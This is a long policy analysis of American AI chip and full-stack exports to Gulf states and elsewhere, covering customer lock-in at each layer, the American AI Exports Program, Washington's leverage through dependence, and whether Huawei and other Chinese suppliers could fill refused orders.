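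CUDA ties a buyer to Nvidia, which is only one American supplier. Humain promised infrastructure that was "open by design" when it announced its partnership with AMD and Cisco, and it can now use competition between Nvidia and AMD to negotiate on price. It remains just as dependent on Washington, which controls both companies' exports.

The cost of leaving also depends on the age of the chips, so lock-in at this layer is weakest when a buyer is due to replace its hardware. Suppose a company pays $1 billion for chips that last five years, and adapting its software and staff to a rival's chips would cost $100 million. If it switches after one year, it also gives up four years of use, worth perhaps $800 million. After five years it needs new chips anyway, so the rival's offer has to be better by only $100 million.

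Cloud services bind customers differently. A ministry that rents computing power from Amazon or Microsoft usually also uses the provider's databases, its system for controlling which employees can see which files, and its tools for detecting faults. Other providers offer similar services, but the details differ, so a ministry that switches has to rewrite the programs that rely on them. Moving the data is easier. A petabyte (a million gigabytes) takes about nine days to transfer over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, and since 2024 the three largest American cloud companies have waived their transfer fees for customers who leave altogether. But many customers are also bound by a promise to spend a certain amount over several years in return for a discount.

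Models are much easier to replace. Many developers, including Chinese ones, accept requests in the format that OpenAI introduced, so a programmer can sometimes change models by editing a web address and a model name. The customer still has to check that the new model does the job properly. Switching can be harder if the customer has trained a closed model further on its own documents, because the altered version usually stays with the model's developer and the customer must repeat the training elsewhere.

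Applications probably bind buyers longest, because employees organize their work around them. A hospital that changes its records system has to convert old files, retrain nurses and reconnect laboratory equipment. But an application may not bind its user to any particular model. According to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026), Salesforce, an American business software company, has assembled an export package that can run AI agents on Salesforce's own models or those of other companies. A customer could stay with Salesforce for twenty years while the underlying models changed many times.

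### Chinese models on American chips

Agreements with Washington largely determine who runs the new data centers in the Gulf. The terms for the Abu Dhabi campus are one example, and Qatar made a similar agreement on November 23, 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the department will authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, including up to 200,000 for data centers that American companies operate and up to 100,000 for QAI, Qatar's national AI company. These terms guarantee American cloud companies a large place in the region. They are weaker evidence of what Gulf customers prefer, since the companies can rent out the computing power to users anywhere.

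Gulf governments have also bought Chinese cloud services. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*, written after the May 2025 agreements, reports that Abu Dhabi's government services platform, TAMM, relied on Tencent Cloud and that Huawei Cloud was helping the Saudi government build a data platform in Riyadh. Having American chips did not stop these governments from choosing Chinese providers for other purposes. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued in its advice to the Commerce Department that selling hardware alone leaves Chinese companies free to offer their own platforms and applications on top of American chips.

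A partner that uses American chips can still build on Chinese models. In September 2025, G42 and Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released K2 Think, a model for mathematical and scientific reasoning. They made it by further training Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and served it on chips from the American company Cerebras. Qwen2.5 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights and run it without Alibaba's help. G42 had given up Huawei equipment to please Washington, yet it still found a Chinese model the most useful starting point. Its reliance on Alibaba's model did not last either, because the second version of K2 Think, in early 2026, used the university's own base model.

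AI Singapore, a government-funded program, made a similar change. It had based earlier versions of Sea-Lion, its language model for Southeast Asia, on models from Meta and Google, but in November 2025 it released a version based on Qwen. Qwen runs well on Nvidia chips, so switching models did not require different hardware.

Broader usage figures also show how quickly users switch models when little ties them to one. On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026, according to a Lawfare analysis. OpenRouter's customers can switch easily and often care about price, so they are not typical of governments or large companies, many of which buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

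Advocates of the exports can reply that Qwen on Nvidia chips is better for the United States than Qwen on Huawei chips. Washington still controls the supply of hardware, and a downloaded model does not need to send data to its developer. This is a reasonable defense of selling chips, but advocates who make it give up the premise that buyers of American chips will also use American models. Buyers also cannot be sure that good Chinese models will always be free. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) describes open-weight models as a way for countries to avoid lock-in, but CNAS has since noted draft Chinese export controls that may signal a change in Beijing's policy. Buyers would keep the models they had already downloaded, though these would gradually fall behind newer ones.

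### The American AI Exports Program

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which established a program to sell the layers together. In *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies*, the White House promises loans, loan guarantees, technical assistance and other support for "full-stack" packages. The Commerce Department was supposed to invite proposals by October 21, 2025, but didn't open applications until April 1, 2026.

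The invitation was for consortia, groups of companies that together could supply a complete package. Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), each package had to cover five layers:

- AI hardware and related infrastructure, including cloud services
- systems for preparing and labeling data
- AI models
- security for the models and systems
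- applications for particular uses, such as health care or farming

An American company must lead each consortium, and no member or local partner may come from a country of concern, such as China. If at least 51 percent of the hardware's value comes from manufacturing in the United States, the department presumes that the package meets its test for American content. That threshold is hard to meet when the main chips come from Taiwan, but packages that miss it can still qualify. The owner of a closed model must be at least 51 percent American. An open-weight model can qualify without an American owner if an American company installs and supports it and its developer does not come from a country of concern.

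The last condition bars a consortium from offering Qwen or DeepSeek, but the call does not prohibit a buyer from downloading Qwen after the sale. The call also lets a buyer take only some of the five layers, even though every consortium must be able to supply all of them.

Foreign companies may lead the hardware or model layer in exceptional cases, but only in packages for their home countries. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, gives the example of the French developer Mistral supplying the models in a package for France. The buyer would then depend on the United States for chips and cloud services, but not for models.

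The department received 78 applications by the June 30 deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reports that Commerce official David Fogel said this was three times the number expected. Former Commerce officials had expected far more applications, according to GPPi, which cites Politico. Both accounts can be right if the department's own estimate was only about 26. The number of applications reflects interest among sellers, who had little to lose by applying, rather than foreign demand.

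On November 16, 2026, the department chose the first 33 consortia, including Salesforce's. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence". American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign governments and companies. Chosen packages get faster export license reviews and priority referrals for federal financing, though the call does not guarantee a license or a loan. On November 30 the department was due to open a second phase in which companies can seek support for a single deal without offering every layer. This makes the program more practical for customers who want one product, but less useful for binding them to the whole stack.

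The program's money is limited. IFP calculates that the two federal lenders most likely to finance the deals have about $305 billion to lend over six years, or roughly $50 billion a year, across all industries. It compares this with the $650 billion that American hyperscalers were expected to invest in AI in 2026 alone. Federal loans could therefore matter in a poor country that private lenders avoid, but they would hardly change the pace of construction in Abu Dhabi. IFP advises against spending the program's money in the Gulf, where American companies are already expanding.

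Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, identify two difficulties in choosing which deals to support. Deals that need government help are the most likely to lack a sound business case, and countries where China is a serious competitor are the most eager to keep both American and Chinese suppliers. Microsoft and G42's proposed one-gigawatt data center in Kenya illustrates the first problem. It has reportedly stalled, and IFP cites it as a warning against building more than customers need.

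If the government avoids such risks, it may take credit for sales that would have happened anyway. IFP suggests tracking how soon data centers open, how heavily customers use them and whether customers renew their cloud contracts. Renewals would come closest to measuring lock-in, although some customers renew because they are satisfied.

### When dependence gives influence

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains how a state can use such dependence. Many economic networks grow around a few hubs, because newcomers prefer to connect where most others already have. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can deny others its use, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian company through which banks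 send each other payment messages. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the United States used SWIFT's data to trace terrorist financing. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks.

The theory suggests that chips alone give Washington a chokepoint over future supplies but little view of how buyers use the machines. Cloud services under American operation provide both. The operator knows its customers, can see roughly how much computing power each one uses, and can close an account. IFP recommends them for countries that are not close allies partly for this reason. The effect of a cut-off differs across the stack:

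| What the buyer uses | Effect of an American cut-off |
|---|---|
| Chips it owns | They keep working, but the buyer gets no new chips, official repairs or software updates |
| An American cloud service | The provider can close the account at once |
| A closed American model | The developer can block access at once |
| An open-weight model it has downloaded | The model keeps working |
| An American application | It may stop at once if it runs on the vendor's servers |

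The threat of a cut-off influences a buyer only if the buyer thinks Washington might carry it out, and recent evidence suggests it might. According to another Lawfare analysis, the US government used export controls in 2026 to shut off access to Anthropic's latest models, then restored it 18 days later. Under the November 2026 rule on chips and remote access, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status under the export rules, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

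Buyers must also believe that good conduct will protect their access. If Washington cuts them off for reasons unrelated to their conduct, foreign governments gain nothing by meeting its demands and have good reason to look for another supplier. The Lawfare analysis attributes the instability of American policy to its cost to American companies, because the country's technical lead depends on their success. That cost limits how long Washington could maintain a cut-off. In Abu Dhabi, a cut-off would also impose costs on the American cloud companies for which the campus is reserved.

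G42's promise to replace its Chinese hardware is the best example of American influence. G42 made the promise shortly after BIS began requiring licenses for chips going to the UAE. According to War on the Rocks, Microsoft's later investment came with an American seat on G42's board and explicit assurances about governance. Humain has also pledged to divest from China to win American trust and investment, according to the American Security Project, a Washington think tank.

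G42 made its promise almost two years before the Commerce Department authorized its first large purchase. The United States had influence because G42 wanted chips it did not yet have, so the case mainly supports controlling exports and rewarding good conduct. It offers much less evidence on whether a country becomes more cooperative once it depends on chips it has already installed. Lawfare's article on leveraging the Gulf deals urged Washington to demand more while it still could. It proposed that Gulf states limit their investments in Chinese AI companies, noting that the venture capital arm of the Saudi oil company Aramco had joined a $400 million funding round for the Chinese developer Zhipu in 2024.

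The July 2026 rule reduced this leverage. When G42 needed licenses, officials could delay one shipment to settle a small dispute. BIS can still remove G42 from the list of approved entities, but such a public and drastic step would be hard to justify over a minor breach. The Qatar agreement preserves more leverage because it spreads the authorizations over about two years, during which BIS will check compliance with the security terms.

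### Sovereignty and second suppliers

Buyers who know that Washington may use their dependence against them have a reason to reduce it. Suppose a country rates the harm of meeting an American demand at 2, and the burden of adding a second supplier, which would end its dependence, at 3. It would give in if it expected only one demand, but if it expected two, the total harm would be 4, so it would add the second supplier instead. The exporter can therefore lose its influence by using it too often, or merely by making buyers expect that it will.

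Many governments now say they want "AI sovereignty", but the term has no settled meaning. The British minister for AI has defined it as having enough strategic leverage to ensure access to the technology, while delegates from more than 100 countries adopted a declaration in February 2026 that described it as "complete independence" from foreign technology platforms, as CNAS reports. The Trump administration has replied that real sovereignty means owning and using the best technology, which in its view is American.

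Governments have often been more pragmatic in their purchases than in their declarations about sovereignty. Honduras spoke of "technological independence" when it launched its sovereign AI platform in November 2025, but the American company MeetKai supplies the country's sovereign AI infrastructure through Hondutel, the state telephone company. In such cases, sovereignty may mean a local partner and a say in how the system works, both of which an American company can offer.

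France has gone further and is moving its Health Data Hub, a national platform for medical research data, off Microsoft's Azure cloud. Winter-Levy and Tawil cite this as an example of the backlash against dependence on American technology. France's health minister had promised in 2020 to make the move within two years. The long delay is good evidence that cloud services are hard to leave, but the decision to move shows that a determined government will eventually do so despite the difficulty.

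Gulf states are also looking for alternatives. According to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX has put money into both Stargate UAE and a European alternative. MGX, Mistral and Nvidia are partners in a planned data center campus near Paris, which gives MGX a second source of models and data centers but not of chips. The Middle East Institute's *From Crude to Compute* (2025) argues for a regional stack shared by the six Gulf monarchies, together with an AI partnership with the United States.

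Countries that want to depend less on the United States can find it hard to build an alternative. After the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, France, Germany and Britain created a payment channel called INSTEX so that European companies could keep trading. It completed only one known transaction and closed in 2023, largely because companies feared losing access to the American market. Countries that want an alternative to Nvidia face a similar problem unless China can supply enough good chips.

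CNAS proposes several ways to reassure buyers. One is confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area that the cloud operator cannot read. The processor can also send the customer a signed report identifying the program it is running. Confidential computing prevents an American cloud company from reading a ministry's health records, but the company could still turn the service off. CNAS also suggests offering American open-weight models, which would keep working after a political dispute.

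Open-weight models reassure partners because Washington would have little power to withdraw them. Chips that a government owns and runs itself are reassuring for the same reason. An exporter can win more customers by giving up some of its power over them, which may be worthwhile when the customer would otherwise choose a Chinese system. But the exporter should then expect mostly commercial benefits and less political influence.

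### Market share and computing power

Many critics of the exports think market share is the wrong measure of success. Suppose American companies sell 90 of every 100 units of the world's AI computing power, and users in the United States hold 70 of them. If 10 of those 70 go to Gulf companies instead, America's share of sales is still 90 percent, but the share held by users in the United States falls to 60 percent. This matters if computing power determines who can train the best models or run the most AI agents. Supporters judge success by whether the world's chips, cloud platforms and development standards remain American, the ideal described in RealClearMarkets' *Export Controls Risk Forfeiting the AI Race* (2026).

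The example also bears on the claim that a larger user base strengthens American technology. Users fund research through their purchases, write software that makes the platform more useful to others, and report faults. CUDA owes much of its strength to these contributions. But when Nvidia can sell every advanced chip it obtains, as it could for most of the period since 2023, a sale to the Gulf mainly replaces a sale to someone else, so Nvidia's total revenue and number of users may hardly change. The Gulf sale would add more if it paid for new factories or if the other customers had no electricity for their chips.

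How far exports spread American technology also depends on who uses the chips. Programmers at Saudi universities who learn CUDA may write software for it throughout their careers. An American company that rents a data center in Saudi Arabia was probably using CUDA already, so the part of Humain's latest Nvidia project that serves an American customer adds few new users of American technology.

Qatar's agreement includes both kinds of export. The 200,000 chips for American-operated data centers keep most of the computing power under American control, but they bind Qatar only to the extent that Qataris use those data centers. Local engineers are more likely to gain experience on the 100,000 chips for QAI, a Qatari state company, and Qatari services are more likely to run on them, which would create the habits that lock-in depends on. But QAI would control that computing power and could run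 Chinese models on it if its agreement with Washington allows.

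## Whether China would supply the chips instead

Supporters of chip sales to the Gulf often argue that refusing a sale just means China will supply the chips instead. If that were certain, refusing would achieve little, because the buyer would still get its chips and would then depend on China for the next ones. In the comparison of exporting with refusing, this amounts to setting *s*, the probability that a rival supplies comparable hardware, close to 1.

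For *s* to be that high, China must make enough AI chips and have some to spare after its own companies have bought theirs. The chips must also be good enough for the buyer, and the buyer must be willing to take them even though Washington would object. If each of these four conditions had a 70 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, *s* would be only 24 percent (0.7^4). *s* also depends on the size of the order, since a supplier that can spare 2,000 chips may not be able to spare 35,000.

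### How many chips China makes

Huawei designs the Ascend series, China's leading AI chips, and relies mainly on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC to make the current models. The most detailed estimate of Huawei's output comes from the research group Epoch AI, which expects 1.5 million chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Epoch estimated how many chips each of Huawei's sources of memory could equip. The last column of the table below converts these results using Epoch's performance figures.

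| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory | H100-equivalents (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign memory, stockpiled or smuggled | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 40,000 |

The total is about 880,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million, or 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch's ranges. The smuggling estimate is the weakest part. Epoch inferred it from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory and calls it highly speculative, but only about 230,000 of the 1.5 million chips depend on it.

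Reports of Huawei's own plans give lower numbers than Epoch's. The Japan Times reported a target of up to 1.6 million dies (single pieces of silicon) for 2026, including dies already in stock. The 910C and the 950 each contain two dies, so this would be enough for at most 800,000 such chips. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reports a plan for 600,000 910Cs, which fits within that total. Both plans date from 2025, and a later Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips matches Epoch's higher figure.

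JP Morgan estimated that Cambricon, one of Huawei's main Chinese competitors, could get 300,000 to 350,000 chips from SMIC in 2026, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. The estimate counts chips at an early stage of manufacturing, so some would not be ready until 2027. Cambricon hoped to produce as many as 500,000, according to 3DTested's *Chinese tech firm Cambricon looks to step into Nvidia void*. Epoch assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of China's output of AI computing power, which would put the national total at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

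### Why China cannot quickly make more

The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. Thousands of tiny wires connect the two, so data arrives fast enough to keep the processor busy. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before US controls took effect around the end of 2024, and Epoch expects this stockpile to run out in 2026.

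Chinese production is only beginning to replace it. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of late November 2026, which suggests that Epoch's figure for chips with Chinese HBM may be optimistic. *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in early December Huawei presented its upcoming Ascend 960DT chip to prospective customers and asked them to supply their own HBM. A Gulf buyer would find that difficult because the memory would probably have to go to China for assembly with the processor, and the United States bans exports of the newer types of HBM to China as a separate product.

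SMIC has more room to expand production of the processors. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC can process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, enough to make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else. But there wouldn't be enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for most of those dies.

SMIC is limited more in the quality of its chips than in how many it can make. Export controls deny it the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, so it fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as the Taiwanese company TSMC does for Nvidia's newest chips. Huawei can compensate by using larger dies, but these are more likely to contain a defect.

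Epoch estimates that with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Even if smuggled HBM amounted to ten times the domestic supply, Huawei would reach only about 11 percent. That much memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch considers the scenario implausible.

### How the chips compare with Nvidia's

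The B300, the GPU in Nvidia's GB300 systems, can perform 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, almost 7 times the Ascend 950's 2 quadrillion. Epoch expects Nvidia's 2027 chips to raise that ratio to about 17.5 to 1.

The gap is smaller for running models than for training them. When a model writes text, the chip repeatedly reads the model's weights from memory, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Huawei's 950DT moves 4 terabytes per second and Nvidia's B300 moves 8. At the prices Epoch assumes, about $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300, the two chips would offer the same memory speed per dollar. A government that mainly wants to run chatbots would therefore give up much less by choosing Huawei.

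Epoch estimates that the 950PR, the version with slower memory, has about half the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's H100. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* places it higher, between the H100 and H200, but that rating appears to rest on 4-bit arithmetic, which those Nvidia chips cannot perform natively. Epoch's figure is the better guide because it compares 8-bit performance, which all three chips support.

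Huawei's chips have performed worse in use than their specifications suggest. The Ascend 910C has about 80 percent of an H100's performance on paper, but researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek put it at 60 percent, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. DeepSeek also tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

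Huawei's best way to compensate for its weaker chips is to connect more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack has 72 GPUs. But CloudMatrix draws nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia systems. Even in the Gulf, where energy is cheap, a data center with a fixed power supply would have much less computing capacity if it used CloudMatrix instead of Nvidia systems.

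### What Chinese customers leave over

Huawei admitted at its annual conference in September 2026 that it cannot meet existing demand for its chips, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). A Chinese company would therefore probably have bought any chip that Huawei exports.

American policy toward China affects how large this domestic demand is. From December 2025 through May 2026, the Commerce Department approved shipments of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). If all of them were H200s, they would provide about as much computing power as Huawei's 2026 output. The approved chips may not all be delivered, and Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero. But any that did arrive would meet some of the demand that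 Huawei now serves, leaving Huawei with more chips to export.

Tighter US restrictions increase Chinese companies' demand for domestic chips. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese alternatives, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026). One reason is the November 2026 rule that makes it harder for them to rent American chips abroad. Their extra orders will compete with foreign customers' orders for Huawei's Ascend chips.

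Beijing could still tell Huawei to supply a foreign buyer before its Chinese customers. Shipping 2,000 chips abroad would have little effect on Chinese AI companies and could be worth it for the prestige. Diverting 100,000 or more would noticeably slow the companies that China is counting on to compete with American ones.

### What Huawei has offered abroad

*Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei offered buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia a couple of thousand chips in 2025. It offered only its second-best model because it could not make enough of its best, the 910C. By late August 2026, Huawei had been trying to sell its Ascend chips abroad for more than a year without a confirmed export.

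Huawei's offer to Egypt that month is the best documented. It proposed 1,408 chips from its 950 series for training and another 600, possibly of an older type, for running trained models. The State Department responded by trying to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026) reports that soon after President Xi Jinping visited Cairo in September, Egypt announced a 200 MW, $1 billion data center using Nvidia technology. A tenth of that money would buy about 2,500 Nvidia B300s, with roughly six times the computing power of Huawei's whole offer.

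Malaysia is the best evidence that China can win orders. In September 2026 it was leaning toward Huawei for a government AI project costing 2 billion ringgit ($494 million), according to Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* describes this as the first known case of a foreign government choosing Chinese AI chips over American ones. The number of Huawei Ascend 910C chips under consideration was unclear, according to *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026). At $20,000 each, the entire budget would buy about 25,000 chips, but it also has to cover the rest of the data center.

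Malaysia now plans two AI systems, one Chinese and one American, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia said to grant US request on AI project to counter China* (2026). The plan changed after Secretary of State Marco Rubio called Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim in late October. 凤凰网's *马来西亚拟建两套主权AI系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the same Bloomberg report, adds that Washington offered $50 million toward the American system, which an IBM-led group would supply. Malaysian officials were reportedly unhappy with the US request, and they still have to decide which government data each system will hold.

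The project shows that American displeasure does not always stop a buyer. Anwar has said that Malaysia leans toward neither power but that he generally finds Beijing easier to deal with, according to The Straits Times' *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia’s China ties* (2026). But Malaysia was considering the 910C in September, two months before the United States began requiring licenses for top chips going there, so the project does not show that Malaysia turned to Huawei because Washington had refused to sell. The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026) reports that Nvidia has since stopped shipping to the region. That halt is a better test of whether buyers turn to China when they can't get American chips, but it has only just begun.

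Gulf companies would risk more than Malaysia by choosing Huawei. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export rules, because Huawei probably obtained them with the help of American technology. G42 has already removed its Huawei equipment to gain access to American chips. If it went back to Huawei, it could lose its place on the list of approved entities, and a few thousand Ascend chips would not make up for that.

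### One Gulf order against China's spare supply

G42's 2025 allowance of 35,000 GB300s, the same as Humain's, is equivalent to about 87,500 H100s. Huawei would have to supply about 175,000 Ascend 950s to match the arithmetic performance of those chips, or 70,000 of the 950DT version to match only their memory speed.

Nobody outside China knows how many chips it would be willing to export. The next table assumes 5 percent of Huawei's 2026 output, or 44,000 H100-equivalents. That assumption is generous, since the Egyptian offer amounted to about 0.1 percent.

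| Order | H100-equivalents | Share of Huawei's 2026 output | Part of the order that 5 percent would fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's offer to Egypt (2,008 chips) | 1,000 | 0.1% | All |
| One Gulf company's 2025 allowance (35,000 GB300s) | 87,500 | 10% | Half |
| Reported plan for the UAE (500,000 chips a year) | 1.25 million | 142% | 3.5% |

The result for the middle row depends on how much Huawei produces and which chips the buyer will accept. If Huawei's output were 6 percent of Nvidia's, the top of Epoch's range, Huawei could fill the order with about 6 percent of its chips. But half of Huawei's chips are 950PRs, whose slow memory makes them poor for training. A buyer that refused them would need about 17 percent of the rest. All the AI chips made in China in 2026 would not be enough to fill the order in the bottom row, even if Chinese companies kept none.

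China could therefore replace an American supplier for a small government system, but probably not for a large Gulf data center. In the earlier example with invented numbers, exporting was worth 4 and refusing was worth 2, given a 30 percent chance that a rival would step in. If that chance is 5 percent, refusing is worth 4.5, which makes it better than exporting.

A buyer might also settle for less than it first wanted. Even if China could supply only half the chips the United States refused to sell, they could run a government's most important services and give Huawei a foothold, so the United States could still lose influence. But the buyer would have far less computing power, which is what some opponents of the sales want.

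### Cloud services and open-weight models

China can compete in AI without exporting chips. A Chinese cloud company can serve foreign customers from data centers in China, although the distance adds delay and some governments require sensitive data to stay in the country. It can also build data centers abroad. Huawei opened a group of them in Riyadh in 2023 for its cloud services, and Alibaba opened its second data center in Dubai in 2025. Many of the services such centers sell, including storage, databases and website hosting, run on ordinary processors, which are easier to obtain than AI chips.

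Lee describes the Chinese presence in the region as broad but not deep. Alhurra, the US-funded broadcaster that published the article, found dozens of agreements since 2018 between large Chinese technology companies and Saudi or Emirati partners. They include Alibaba's work on Saudi smart-city projects and Baidu's research partnerships on cloud computing and self-driving cars. The largest contract with a published value was a $206 million joint venture with SenseTime, a facial recognition company, in 2022. Many terms are secret, so the true total could be much higher, but the known projects need far less computing power than training a leading model.

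AI services from the cloud still use scarce chips. An Ascend chip in China that is processing queries for a Saudi ministry cannot serve a Chinese customer at the same time. But cloud services give China more flexibility than chip exports, because the cloud company keeps the chip and can reassign it to another customer when demand changes.

This limit barely applies to open-weight models. Once Alibaba has trained a Qwen model, another thousand users can download it at hardly any cost to Alibaba, and they provide the chips themselves. Selling Nvidia chips to a Gulf company may help Qwen spread, since the company needs chips to run it. Refusing the sale would make it harder for the company to run any large model locally, and might lead it to use a Chinese company's online service instead. The popularity of Chinese models is therefore poor evidence that China could supply the chips.

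### The comparison with 5G

Advocates of chip exports often cite Huawei's 5G equipment as a warning. In the 2010s Huawei sold mobile network equipment across Asia, Africa, the Middle East and Europe, often at low prices and with loans from Chinese state banks. The sales paid for research and gave its engineers experience. When the US government began urging other countries to exclude Huawei from 5G, many already had its 4G equipment, and adding Huawei's 5G was cheaper than switching to another supplier. On this view, each chip sale the US refuses gives Huawei another market in which to repeat that success.

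Foreign customers could help Huawei improve its AI chips by finding faults and writing software for them, but Chinese developers can do this on a much larger scale. Epoch thinks Chinese developers' feedback could improve CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, though this is still at an early stage. A few thousand chips in Egypt or Malaysia would add little to what Huawei can learn from well over a million in China. More foreign orders also would not help Huawei expand while it is short of memory and already has more customers than it can supply.

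Huawei was also much stronger in 5G than it is in AI chips. Its 5G equipment was among the best available, and it could make enough of it until American controls cut off its chip supply in 2020. The United States had no large manufacturer of its own, so it had to recommend the European companies Ericsson and Nokia. The leading AI chip suppliers are American, and Epoch expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030.

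Malaysia's experience with 5G suggests that an early supplier does not necessarily keep its rivals out. The country first chose Ericsson and later let Huawei take part. In his call to Anwar, Rubio argued that if Malaysia could make room for a Chinese company in its telephone networks, it could make room for American companies in its AI project.

The warning may become more relevant as Chinese production grows. Huawei plans to release the Ascend 960 in 2027. It is exploring markets including Malaysia and Egypt (The Straits Times, *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, 2026) and considering Latin America (Patrick, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*, 2026). Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Five percent of that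 would be seven to ten times G42's 2025 allowance, although buyers will probably want much more computing power by then.

Chips that a Gulf company installs in 2026 will need replacing around 2031, when China may for the first time have large numbers to sell. If Washington refused a large order in 2026, China would be unlikely to fill it, but it might be able to fill one around 2031.

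## The argument that exports attract investment

If China could not fill a large Gulf order in 2026, the United States could refuse such an order without losing the buyer to China, but it would still give up whatever the buyer offers in return. Supporters of the sales expect three economic gains: revenue for American chip companies, Gulf investment in data centers in the United States, and sites abroad where American companies can get electricity quickly.

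Revenue is the easiest benefit to estimate. At about $40,000 a chip, the 35,000 chips in G42's 2025 allowance would bring Nvidia $1.4 billion, and the reported plan for 500,000 chips a year would bring $20 billion annually. But as long as Nvidia can sell every advanced chip it obtains, most of this money would come from other customers anyway. The case for the exports therefore depends mainly on the capital and electricity that partner states offer.

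### What the Gulf states have pledged

In March 2025 the UAE announced that it would invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Semafor's *UAE delivers on US investment pledge* (2026) describes the plan as a framework for investments and procurement, so an Emirati airline's order for Boeing aircraft can count toward it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) announced further deals during the president's visit in May 2025.

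Saudi Arabia first pledged $600 billion over four years, then raised the figure to $1 trillion on November 18, 2025, the day before the Commerce Department authorized Humain's chips. The smaller pledge meant an average of $150 billion a year, according to AGBI's *UAE's $1.4trn US investment pledge is political positioning* (2025), or about 14 percent of the Saudi economy. Callen, in *The Saudi Trade and Investment Commitment to the United States in Perspective*, judged that the $1 trillion pledge would be extremely difficult to meet. Steptoe's *The Economic Risks Behind the United States' $10 Trillion Investment Deals* notes that the Saudi package includes a large amount of exports.

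Patterson reports in *Disappearing Gulf Capital* that the Saudi sovereign wealth fund also plans to invest a smaller share of its money abroad. Its governor said in April 2026 that international investments would fall from 30 to 20 percent of the fund's total. Twenty percent of the $925 billion fund is $185 billion for all foreign countries combined.

The May 2025 AI agreement reportedly requires the UAE to invest in American data centers at least as large and powerful as those it builds at home. Under that requirement, the UAE would have to invest in at least 200 MW of data centers in the United States to match the 200 MW that Khazna finished in December 2026.

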